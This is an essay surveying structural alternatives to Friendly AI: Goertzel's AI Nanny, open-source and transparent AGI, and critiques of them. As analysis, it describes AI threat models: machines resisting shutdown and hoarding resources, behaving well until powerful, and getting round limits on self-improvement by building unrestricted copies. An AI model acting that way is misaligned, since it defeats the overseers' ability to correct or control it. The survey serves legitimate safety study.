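# Structural alternatives to Friendly AI: the AI Nanny, open-source AGI, transparency and many cooperating AGIs

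## Why AGI builders looked for alternatives to Friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a human. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which does well in one domain, such as chess, but often has to be heavily reworked or redesigned from scratch for anything else. Nobody had built an AGI by 2010, but a small community was already arguing about what would happen if somebody did.

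That community had two overlapping camps. People around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research group in California, held that someone must work out how to give an AGI goals that stay good for humans before anyone builds one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known thinker, called a machine with such goals "Friendly AI". The other camp was made up of people trying to build AGI, of whom Ben Goertzel was the most prolific, and writers sympathetic to them. They doubted that anyone could solve friendliness through theory alone. They proposed instead a temporary AI guardian, open code, projects that outsiders can see into, many AGIs that check one another, and AGI grown inside the human network. These schemes can be called "structural proposals", since they work through projects, institutions and other AIs more than through one machine's goals.

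### The case for solving friendliness first

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013), after Singularity University had bought its annual conference and the two organizations wanted to stop people confusing their names.

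The Institute's worry began with recursive self-improvement. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at making the next improvement, and the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this process could escalate into an "intelligence explosion". The speed matters a great deal because a soft takeoff, which takes years, gives people time to notice trouble and react. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in days or weeks.

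In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger from a superintelligent machine is indifference, not the resentment found in robot stories, because the machine may have other uses for the energy and materials humans need to survive. It might also behave well while it was weak, since bad behavior would get it destroyed before it achieved its goal, so good behavior in testing would prove little. Its shift from weak to powerful might be sudden. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there could be more than enough hardware to run many fast copies of it. They conceded that the easiest improvements might run out early and slow progress, but they still thought the first AI with human-like research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and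 policymakers had adequate safety measures.

If all of that is right, there is little room for trial and error, and the machine's goals have to be good before the explosion starts. Friendly AI is therefore meant to have benevolent motives that stay stable while the machine rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained this stability with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. Most goals should be stable for the same reason. The hard part is choosing the right goal at the outset, and adding a conscience module to restrain the machine against its preferences would not help. They added that human values are extremely complicated, and that freezing them would also be a mistake, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

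The claim that a machine would compete for resources came from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, which Goertzel co-edited. The argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because then it would play no more chess. More energy, matter and computing power would let it play more or better chess, and nothing in a chess goal counts against hurting the people who own these things. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would neglect chess, and a reason to rewrite itself, because a better program would play better from then on. Omohundro called these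 tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, though he allowed for some odd exceptions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that some people in his audiences reacted to the argument by standing up, red in the face, and shouting.

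### The builders and their allies

Goertzel ran Novamente, a company that made AI characters for online games and virtual worlds, and led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's code. In the blog post *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (2010), he described CogPrime, a design he had been refining since about 1996. OpenCog had implemented perhaps 40% of it, though he added that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's functions. He wanted 33 people and about $25 million over five years to build an "AGI toddler", a childlike system in a robot or a virtual world that his team could teach and study. He and Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, wrote the most systematic statement of the builders' position, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012).

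Omohundro belongs partly with the builders because his firm, Self-Aware Systems, was developing a new kind of software, but his contribution to this debate was theoretical. The other allies also mostly theorized. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had published *Superintelligent Machines* in 2002 and argued for government regulation of AGI. J. Storrs Hall wrote *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* (2007). Mark Waser linked greater intelligence with greater cooperation, so he considered friendly machines nearly inevitable. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, thought that engineering an AGI was of secondary importance because the real new intelligence on Earth was the "global brain", a single thinking system made up of humanity, its computers and its networks. These people did not form a school. Goertzel and Pitt expected AGI to outgrow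 any system in which humans were a significant part, a prospect Heylighen played down, and they had little hope of the regulation that Hibbard wanted.

The builders and the Institute also overlapped. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the project's wiki page as of early 2009, lists the Institute as a founding sponsor and major funder alongside Novamente. From January 2008 the Institute paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and for Pitt's part-time work. Goertzel had the title of Director of Research at the Institute in those years, though by his own account he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The tie weakened when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, whose presidency Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates from 2009, and the Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. Goertzel stayed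 on as an adviser. By 2012 he and Pitt were reporting that the Institute, which had co-founded an open-source project, now preferred closed development. They do not elaborate, and the Institute had moved away from their project, so their account may overstate the shift.

The dispute became public in October 2010, in the comments under Goertzel's post about money. One anonymous reader was glad that Goertzel lacked the funding, because friendliness remained unsolved and a self-improving system would only bring the end of the world closer. Goertzel replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he had seen no careful argument that this was likely. He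 proposed building early AGIs, studying their ethics by experiment and developing the theory from the results.

Goertzel was paraphrasing there. The Institute's own 2010 paper claims only that a broad range of designs *could* cause extinction if developed as far as an intelligence explosion. The commenters who provoked Goertzel had made stronger claims.

### Three obstacles to a proof

Goertzel and Pitt gave three reasons for doubting that anyone could prove an AGI friendly. The proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long tried to formalize human morality without success. If the proof depended on the machine's surroundings, somebody would also have to formalize the physical world, and physics had no complete and consistent theory.

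The missing mathematics might still be found, but the lack of a definition is a more fundamental problem, and the Institute recognized it too. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel and Pitt objected that there are many ways to turn this into a program, and that choosing among them would take a series of subtle human judgments, so the moral disagreement would remain within the software.

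The Institute had a partial answer to the problem of the physical world. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to prove what the machine was trying to do, rather than how things would turn out. Nobody could have shown by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Because code runs on a chip that behaves almost perfectly predictably, they thought strong guarantees about the machine's goals might be possible even after it had modified itself a million times. This approach narrows what a proof has to cover, but it works best for a goal like checkmate, which the program can represent completely. For a goal about human welfare, the machine has to identify humans in the world and tell whether they are doing well, so the goal can't be defined without referring to the physical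 world.

Goertzel also wrote in the October 2010 post that he suspected any system reaching high general intelligence on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable at its core. He thought GOLEM, his design for a goal-preserving AI, might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to build. He and Pitt therefore gave up on guarantees, though they said they would love to be proven wrong, and aimed for AGI that was significantly more likely than not to be friendly.

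### Why they expected no ban

Doubts about a proof would matter less if governments could delay AGI while the theorists worked. Some people wanted restrictions, including Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who called for them in 2000. Goertzel and Pitt thought an effective ban very unlikely. They considered the question separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes useful human-level AGI look plainly possible to the public and policymakers, as the Soviet satellite did for space flight.

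After an AGI "Sputnik moment", they argued, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious for a worldwide ban to hold. Some countries might ban the work, but others would press on and gain a growing advantage while diplomats negotiated. Cheating would also be easy, because an AGI program need not leave physical traces that other nations can detect from a distance, as a nuclear test does. A failed ban might even be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperating countries to "rogue nations" and lower the odds that the first AGI came from people who cared about its ethics. They thought there might be time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but only if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

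Before such a moment, it is hard to say what to ban. Narrow AI already ran search engines, trading desks and military logistics, and no government was going to order Google back to the search technology of 1997. An inspector probably wouldn't stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing approved statistics with better machine learning code. No one could say when narrow AI becomes a step toward AGI, either. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI and reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt found one technology that governments had slowed, nuclear power, but its benefits were modest, its risks were immediate, and it was easy to define what to restrict.

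This is a persuasive case against a blanket ban, but it is weaker against narrower controls, such as rules for very large projects. The point about cheating also assumes that AGI work is easy to hide, which is much more plausible for a team of 33 people than for a project that needs enormous data centers. Goertzel also had a stake in the matter. In his October 2010 post, he hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to bring in funding for OpenCog and other AGI projects. Two years later, he argued that nobody could stop the work after such a demonstration.

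The Institute had no such stake but came to much the same view of treaties. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global agreement difficult to enforce, and gave this as a reason to focus on the machine's motives. The builders expected neither a ban nor a proof, so they could only try to shape the conditions under which AGI would arrive.

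### The proposals and their dates

- **AGI inside the global brain:** Heylighen described the "global superorganism" in 2007, and Goertzel and Pitt made a close link between AGI and the global brain one of their nine methods in 2012.
- **Open-source AGI:** Hibbard published "Open source AI" in 2008.
- **Many AGIs that check one another:** Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, a talk given on 22 February, looked at how cooperation and competition might inform the design of beneficial systems. Goertzel and Pitt drew on it in 2012.
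- **The AI Nanny**, a mildly superhuman guardian that would hold back superintelligence for a limited time: Goertzel floated it in blog comments in October 2010, and his full paper came out in 2012.
- **Nine ways to tilt open-source AGI toward friendliness:** Goertzel and Pitt, February 2012.
- **Transparency for AGI projects:** Hibbard had tied this to open source from the start, and Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defended a public petition for it on 16 March 2016.

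## The AI Nanny: a temporary guardian to delay superintelligence

Goertzel's boldest idea for shaping those conditions was to build one AGI early, which he called an AI Nanny. It would be somewhat smarter than people, and it would watch the whole planet and stop anyone from creating a superintelligence until humanity had worked out how to do so safely. Then it would hand over control.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reached the idea by elimination. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted society to give up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel thought regulators were too slow and unsophisticated to enforce such a fine distinction. Bill Joy wanted to give up far more. Goertzel answered that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He thought Yudkowsky's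 Friendly AI would be the best outcome, but that nobody had any idea how to build it. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected machines to replace humanity and urged people to accept that.

None of this satisfied Goertzel, and he came "gradually and reluctantly" to the view that a limited machine might give people enough time to find something better. He disliked the idea, describing himself as a rebel who hates bosses. He ended the essay by asking more people to think about the Nanny and its alternatives, rather than to build it.

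### A deliberate obstacle to the singularity

The academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), came out the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of what will have stopped the singularity if none happens. Chalmers used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues in three steps. There will be human-level AI within centuries. Within decades after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+. Within further decades there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.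 A nuclear war would be a situational defeater. A defeater is motivational if people or the machines themselves do not want to continue, or if somebody actively prevents the work by legal, financial or military means.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he doubted that active prevention could last indefinitely. The consensus among cadets and staff he spoke with at West Point was that the American government would not even attempt prevention, because holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power developed superintelligence first.

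Goertzel's Nanny is a motivational defeater that people would build on purpose. Chalmers had already mentioned machines designed to be disinclined to create successors. The Nanny would have little inclination to improve itself and would also stop others from building superintelligence. It might last longer than a human ban, since its policy would not change with an election.

The 2012 paper allows for a guardian that either delays the singularity or blocks it forever. The essay favors only delay, probably because it is about what humanity should consider doing, whereas the paper is about what might plausibly happen.

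### The machine and its orders

Goertzel put the Nanny's intelligence above the human level, "but not too dramatically so", roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. That gap is much smaller than the one between humans and mice, which is used to define AI++. It is still large enough to raise doubt about whether humans could supervise the Nanny, since apes have never supervised humans.

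The machine would have access to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its software would hold an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel listed seven:

- a strong inhibition against changing these goals;
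- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence;
- an order to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common resources such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against doing anything with an outcome that most people, by a wide margin, would reject "if they knew about the action in advance";
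- a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

He offered this as a sketch of a class of systems, not a specification. Goertzel and Pitt described a slightly different version a few months later. It needs only human-level intelligence and is not inclined to reproduce itself. It leaves science and thought fairly free, but forcibly blocks premature work on highly advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology and radical brain enhancement. The essay's Nanny gives up control at a deadline, whereas theirs does so once people understand AGI design and ethics well enough.

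Anyone can check whether a fixed date has arrived, but Goertzel admitted that he had picked 200 years for convenience, and the right moment could come much sooner or much later. If humanity solved the problem after 20 years, it would have to wait another 180, but he wrote that people would not be dying in the meantime and that a little patience is a virtue. If it had solved nothing after 200 years, it could launch the Nanny again. A rule based on understanding avoids the arbitrary date, but somebody has to judge when the understanding is sufficient, and the Nanny is the one with the power to act on that judgment.

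### The five premises

Goertzel rested the case for trying to build a Nanny on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if someone wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
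4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI, or any other technology, with a predictably high chance of launching a fully positive singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The first four premises are empirical and the fifth is normative. Goertzel considered each empirical premise likely but not certain. He thought recent trends strongly implied the first three, and that the fourth was common sense given current science and engineering. He illustrated the growth of destructive power by asking readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists, first at the time he was writing and then two decades later.

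The premises about technology and monitoring support the view that ordinary government will not be enough. The premise about difficulty explains why humanity should not simply wait for Friendly AI, and the value judgment explains why the guardian should be temporary. Even if all five are true, it does not follow that humanity should try to build a Nanny, because they do not guarantee that a Nanny would be safe or that its builders would finish before someone else built a more dangerous machine.

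### The race to finish first

Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, raised the problem of timing. He argued that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AGI of the same intelligence because it needs a great deal of extra engineering. By the time its builders get it to some level *n*, other researchers will have pushed ordinary AGI to level *n* + 1, and the Nanny will already be obsolete. A coordinated worldwide Manhattan Project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but Chalmers thought it far from clear that anyone could organize one. A single breakaway project could lead to something worse than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

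In 2011, Goertzel had answered the related question of how the Nanny would recognize a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He compared the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. That answer works once the Nanny is in charge, but Chalmers's worry concerns the years before it exists, when several well-funded laboratories are working without its supervision.

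The order of arrival also mattered in Chalmers's original article. He wrote that a singularity may well be inevitable if the first AI+ greatly values creating more intelligent successors, but that other AI+ systems may be able to control such a machine if it arrives later. A Nanny therefore has to come first, or very nearly first, to be useful.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that it is unclear whether a Nanny is easier to build than an AGI that improves itself dramatically and unpredictably. They imagined one team working on a Nanny while another hurried toward a singularity, each with its own version of the same code, perhaps OpenCog's. This does not contradict the fourth premise, which compares the Nanny only with a machine that is predictably good. But a team that is careless about its AGI's goals does not have to solve Friendly AI, so the Nanny's builders would have to finish before such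 a team, and Goertzel and Pitt gave no reason to expect that they would.

### Who would control it?

Launching an AI Nanny would take more power than any institution has. Goertzel accepted the objection that it would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He thought both were conceivable and expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders saw how serious the risks were.

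This concession comes with a hopeful forecast that fits poorly with Goertzel and Pitt's argument that a worldwide ban on AGI would not hold. Handing the world's cameras and robots to one machine requires much more trust than a ban does. Governments that could agree to that could probably agree to a treaty. Otherwise, only the unilateral route would remain, and Goertzel and Pitt asked how a Nanny could come to power ethically but left the question open.

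Another critic suspected that the developers would secretly add an override so that the Nanny obeyed only them. Goertzel replied that if others suspected a hidden password, some of them would probably capture the developers and torture them for it, so the developers would have good reason not to create one. He added that an open, international and democratic process would make such a trick less likely. The torture argument is weak, because suspicion endangers the developers whether or not the password exists, and a developer who really did control the Nanny would have little to fear from kidnappers. An open process would be a much better safeguard, but a party that installs the Nanny without asking anyone would not have one.

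He was less troubled by the surveillance, which he thought was coming anyway. He cited David Brin's prediction in *The Transparent Society* that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. Brin's arrangement includes "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch those who hold power, whereas the Nanny's cameras would report to a single machine.

Goertzel agreed with the complaint that the whole scheme is odious. He wrote that government is odious too, but that without it gangs of armed thugs would impose something worse. He argued that people did not need government in the Stone Age, when there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies, and that they likewise had not needed a Nanny so far. He asked critics for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

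That argument is only as strong as his case against the alternatives. The comparison with government is also incomplete, because people can vote a government out, flee it or overthrow it, whereas under the Nanny they could only try to persuade it or, failing that, wait up to 200 years for its rule to end.

### Drift, misreading and mistakes

Critics also asked why the Nanny would keep its original goals once it held so much power. Goertzel had a substantive reply. He said that the maxim "absolute power corrupts absolutely" is about human psychology, and that a machine whose architecture inclines it to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them. The Institute believed much the same, as its example of Gandhi and the pill shows.

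Goertzel was less convincing on Omohundro, whose paper critics cited as proof that any AI would seek resources and power. He called the paper an instant classic but described its arguments as mainly evolutionary. He wrote that they apply to an AI that competes for survival with others of roughly equal power, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals. But Omohundro's chess robot has no rivals either, and it still has reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, as would a Nanny with a mandate to abolish disease.

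Goertzel also relied on part of the argument he was dismissing. One of Omohundro's drives is a machine's tendency to protect its goals, and this tendency would keep the Nanny's goals unchanged for 200 years. But it would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one.

The objection Goertzel found hardest is that nobody can specify the goals precisely and that the Nanny might come to interpret them in ways its makers never intended. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard was the mandate to be open-minded, but he admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret that mandate too and then cling to its misreading of its other goals. He advised people to get a feel for the machine before giving it too much power, and he fell back on the claim that the alternatives were worse. He did not mention that the safeguard covers only the possibility that the Nanny misunderstands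 its goals, not the possibility that it understands them perfectly and the goals were a mistake.

And what if somebody sees a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody can undo it? Goertzel's entire reply was "Oops."

The answer is honest and concedes the objection in full. It also creates a particular problem for him, because he wanted people to learn by experiment how to make AGI safe, and engineers could experiment on a Nanny only until it took over the world.

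### Does a safe Nanny require Friendly AI?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute raised the main technical objection in 2012. According to GreaterWrong's wiki page *Nanny AI*, they held that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, which would make the task "FAI-complete". A Nanny needs precise goals, because a vague order to a machine with that much power could be disastrous, and it needs values that remain stable for as long as it rules. If Muehlhauser and Salamon were right, the Nanny is no shortcut and the fourth premise fails.

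Goertzel had already responded to a stronger version of this objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AGI that keeps its friendly goals. He found this "wholly implausible". He wrote that keeping goals intact through radical self-improvement raises thorny philosophical problems and unforeseeable engineering ones, and that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves uncertainty that is almost surely irreducible. By comparison, the Nanny was "merely" a very difficult and very large science and engineering project. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument requires only that the Nanny involve most of the same problems as Friendly AI, and going through the seven goals is a fair way to check whether it does.

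The mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity requires a definition of disease, and people disagree about whether deafness and old age qualify. To tell whether a death is involuntary, the machine needs an account of consent that covers people who are depressed or under pressure. It could also satisfy the wording of the mandate in terrible ways, for instance by preventing births until nobody was left to fall ill. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a more general example, in which a machine ordered to maximize the satisfaction of human preferences might modify people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to provide.

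Most people would object to all of that, so the inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose ought to catch such cases. But this makes the design depend heavily on one clause. To obey it, the machine has to predict what billions of people would think of an action they have never heard of, and decide what "if they knew" means. Suppose the Nanny plans to add a drug to the water supply. People might accept the plan after hearing about the benefits, reject it after hearing about the side effects, and accept it again after learning how rare those are. Their answer depends on what they learn and who tells them, and a machine with the Nanny's reach could influence both before it acts. The clause also doesn't protect minorities, since a policy that ruined the lives of one person in ten could pass if the other nine did not mind.

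The wiki page paraphrases the clause as a reluctance to act against "humanity's extrapolated desires", which makes it sound like Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel's wording is more modest. It works as a veto on particular actions, and it requires assuming only that people know about the action, not that they know more and think faster in general. But both proposals require a program to work out a judgment that people have not made, so Goertzel and Pitt's complaint about the subtle choices behind Yudkowsky's version applies here too, though less severely.

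The mandate to prevent threatening technologies covers too much. It would rule out a better off switch for the Nanny, since an off switch would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. It would also rule out strong encryption, if a secret laboratory might use it. The designers would have to specify which threats the Nanny must tolerate, and in particular make it tolerate people who want to correct it or shut it down. Designers of a Friendly AI have to solve that problem too, unless they get everything right the first time.

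Goertzel's mandate to be open-minded partly addresses this by obliging the Nanny to listen. But the Nanny must then identify the "intelligent, thoughtful humans" whose suggestions count and judge how far to let them influence it. A clever faction can talk it into almost anything if it changes its mind too easily, and the mandate is useless if it hardly ever does. The designers have to find the right balance before launch, because the inhibition against changing goals will protect whatever they choose.

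Goertzel's wording requires the Nanny to cede control within 200 years to a more intelligent successor, and it allows the handover at any time before then. He presumably meant a successor that is also good. In that case, somebody has to tell a friendly superintelligence from an unfriendly one that behaves well until it is in charge, so somebody has to have solved Friendly AI by the deadline. The Nanny would only give people more time for that task, which is all Goertzel wanted from it.

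The two remaining goals are the inhibitions against self-change. A rule against changing goals is harder to apply if the goals are more than lines in a file. Goertzel and Pitt recommended that an AGI hold its top goals within a network of related concepts and keep expanding its understanding of them. If the machine's concept of "disease" or "human" shifted over a century of learning, its behavior would shift too, even if nobody had edited the goals. The rule against rapid gains in intelligence requires a way to measure intelligence, and it would still allow slow gains to add up. A machine that became 2 percent more capable each year, on whatever scale, would be about 52 times as capable after 200 years.

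Muehlhauser and Salamon's suspicion holds up well for precise goals but less well for stability. The goals about welfare, majority opinion and correction all require the machine to represent human values or judgment, the part of Friendly AI that nobody knew how to specify.

### What slow self-improvement would buy

A Friendly AI has to keep its goals through an open-ended series of rewrites, each made by a smarter version of itself. A machine that improves slowly avoids most of this difficulty. Its engineers could examine each change before the next arrived and compare the machine's behavior with that of the year before. They would also have some experience with machines at that level of intelligence. Goertzel accepted that this would keep the Nanny from becoming dramatically more intelligent, and he thought the tradeoff worthwhile for a limited time.

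A temporary guardian can also have cruder values. A Nanny only has to avoid disaster for two centuries and then leave, whereas a Friendly AI that takes charge permanently has to get the whole human future right, including the parts nobody has thought of yet. This lower standard is the best reason to think that a Nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI. But the argument depends on the Nanny leaving, because crude values would do far more damage if it stayed.

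The limit on self-improvement might not hold either. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI might treat such a limit as an obstacle to its goals and look for a way around it. An AGI that is reluctant to improve itself might also come to want to remove that reluctance, and it would eventually do so if this desire were stronger than the reluctance. Even an AGI that wanted to stay as it was could build a copy of itself without the reluctance and let the copy improve. The Nanny would have a motive to get around the limit, since a smarter machine would be better at curing diseases and finding secret AGI projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that limits of this kind could still help people control less sophisticated AGIs, but the Nanny in Goertzel's essay is as far above humans as humans are above apes.

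Sotala and Yampolskiy were cautious about the proposal as a whole. They wrote that the Nanny "seems to have promise", but they could not tell whether anyone could make it work. It would need precise goals in order to stop other AGIs without harming people, and they were not sure how much easier those goals would be to define than the goals of an unrestricted AGI. They also noted that its makers could give it values in any of the usual ways, by programming in an ethical theory, letting it learn, or combining the two. Because the Nanny is a job for an AGI rather than a method of making one safe, it inherits the difficulties of whichever method its makers choose. Sotala and Yampolskiy left it off their list of the most promising proposals, though they did include built-in motivational weaknesses, a category that covers limits on self-improvement.

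### Delay without a Nanny

The best-known calls for delay in 2025 relied on governments for enforcement, not on an AI. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called for an international halt, with monitoring of large collections of advanced chips and states ready to use force against anyone who built outside the agreement. In October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably. The call for an international halt was a change of emphasis for Yudkowsky, who in 2010 had put the machine's motives ahead of treaties.

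A halt of this kind does not require anyone to build an AGI first. Nobody has to write goals for a guardian, so the objection that a safe Nanny is FAI-complete does not apply, and no Nanny team has to finish before its reckless rivals. Inspectors would look for chips and data centers, which are easier to find than ideas. But people would have to wait without the Nanny's help. Goertzel could recommend patience because his machine would abolish disease and involuntary death in the meantime, and a treaty offers nothing comparable. A treaty would also need the cooperation between great powers that Goertzel hoped would become easier with time.

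The October statement sets a condition for ending the delay instead of a date, so it is closer to Goertzel and Pitt than to Goertzel's essay.

Some of Goertzel's views from 2011 have held up well. When critics told him that AGI was too hard, he pointed to a survey at the AGI-09 conference, which suggested that a good number of professional AI researchers thought human-level AGI possible within a few decades. He guessed that a determined effort could produce a Nanny in a couple of decades. Few people would now dismiss the idea by arguing that AGI is out of reach. He has also been right, so far, that nobody would halt the technology.

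Goertzel's reasons for thinking that nobody *could* halt it look weaker than they did. Companies train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of specialized chips, in data centers that use a lot of electricity, so humans have more to monitor than he expected. The premise that doing great damage takes fewer and fewer resources has held up only partly for AI. Training a leading system has become so expensive that only a few organizations can afford it, but running a copy of a trained model costs very little by comparison.

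The fourth premise, that a Nanny is much easier to build than a reliably good superintelligence, has held up least well. Goertzel thought that turning an AGI into a Nanny was "probably not too much of an issue" for flexible systems with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA. He allowed that it might be a more serious problem for an AGI whose designers understood its inner workings poorly, such as one that closely imitated the human brain. His intuition was that systems with explicit goals would come first. The leading systems of 2026 are instead large neural networks that learn from data, and their developers cannot inspect them to find a list of goals.

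These networks do make one of the seven goals seem more plausible than it did in 2011. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can predict fairly well what most people would object to. But the Nanny would also have to act on those predictions, even when doing so conflicted with its other goals and nobody could force it to. No developer yet knows how to guarantee that.

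## Open-source AGI instead of a secret project

The AI Nanny would give one machine, and perhaps its programmers, power over everyone. Advocates of open-source AGI wanted to prevent that concentration of power. Open-source developers publish their code and let anyone read, copy and change it, as the developers of the Linux operating system do. Goertzel ran OpenCog this way.

### Hibbard's political argument

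Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) begins with the distribution of power rather than the quality of software. He expected superintelligent machines to do every job better than people, which under existing laws would leave everyone unemployed and make the machines' owners enormously rich. People would also buy extensions for their own brains, so their intelligence would depend on what they could afford, and those with less might not even understand the languages in which the most intelligent people and machines discussed politics. Hibbard thought stopping a small group from using AI to rule everyone else was just as important as addressing the threat writers usually described, that of AI against humanity.

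Hibbard modeled his remedy on how societies deal with officials and company directors. These people are agents, who make decisions on behalf of others and are always tempted to serve themselves. Transparency guards against this because the people they represent can see what they do. Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and the leaders who control the money for it, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", although neither law nor public opinion yet recognized this. Once they did, the designers would owe everyone transparency, including a public design.

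Hibbard's other argument for openness was that outsiders could catch errors. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had argued against Yudkowsky that nobody could prove what an AI would achieve in the physical world. Hibbard thought this also applied to Yudkowsky's narrower aim of proving what the machine intends. He wrote that intentions exist in a physical machine, so someone who cannot prove anything about the physical world cannot prove that the intentions will last. The Institute's point about predictable chips partly answers this, but Hibbard's practical advice applies whether or not there is a proof. If there is none, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Outsiders should still check any proposed proof, because such proofs often contain mistakes, and they should check that the design meets its conditions.

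Hibbard found the Singularity Institute's politics "puzzling" because, in his reading, Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for public opinion and politics while insisting on strict constraints for every AI design. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if not governments, and whether the Institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He also wondered why it worked so hard to publicize AI if it thought so little of the public. He acknowledged that its leadership was becoming more diffuse and that it was sponsoring OpenCog. The sponsorship soon lapsed, and the Institute's later doubts about treaties left his question about enforcement unanswered.

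He offered evidence from his own career. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he called the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualization. None of his fears came true, and its users' generosity kept surprising him, whereas a proprietary system in his department suffered from mistrust and technical problems. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also weak evidence about AGI, because nobody can do much harm with a visualization program.

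### How a closed group can fail

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also cited Linus's law, which holds that if enough people read the code, somebody will easily find each bug. They thought outsiders could find mistakes in the design as well as in the code. A closed group might have a sound theory of friendliness but write a program that does not follow it, and nobody outside would be able to notice.

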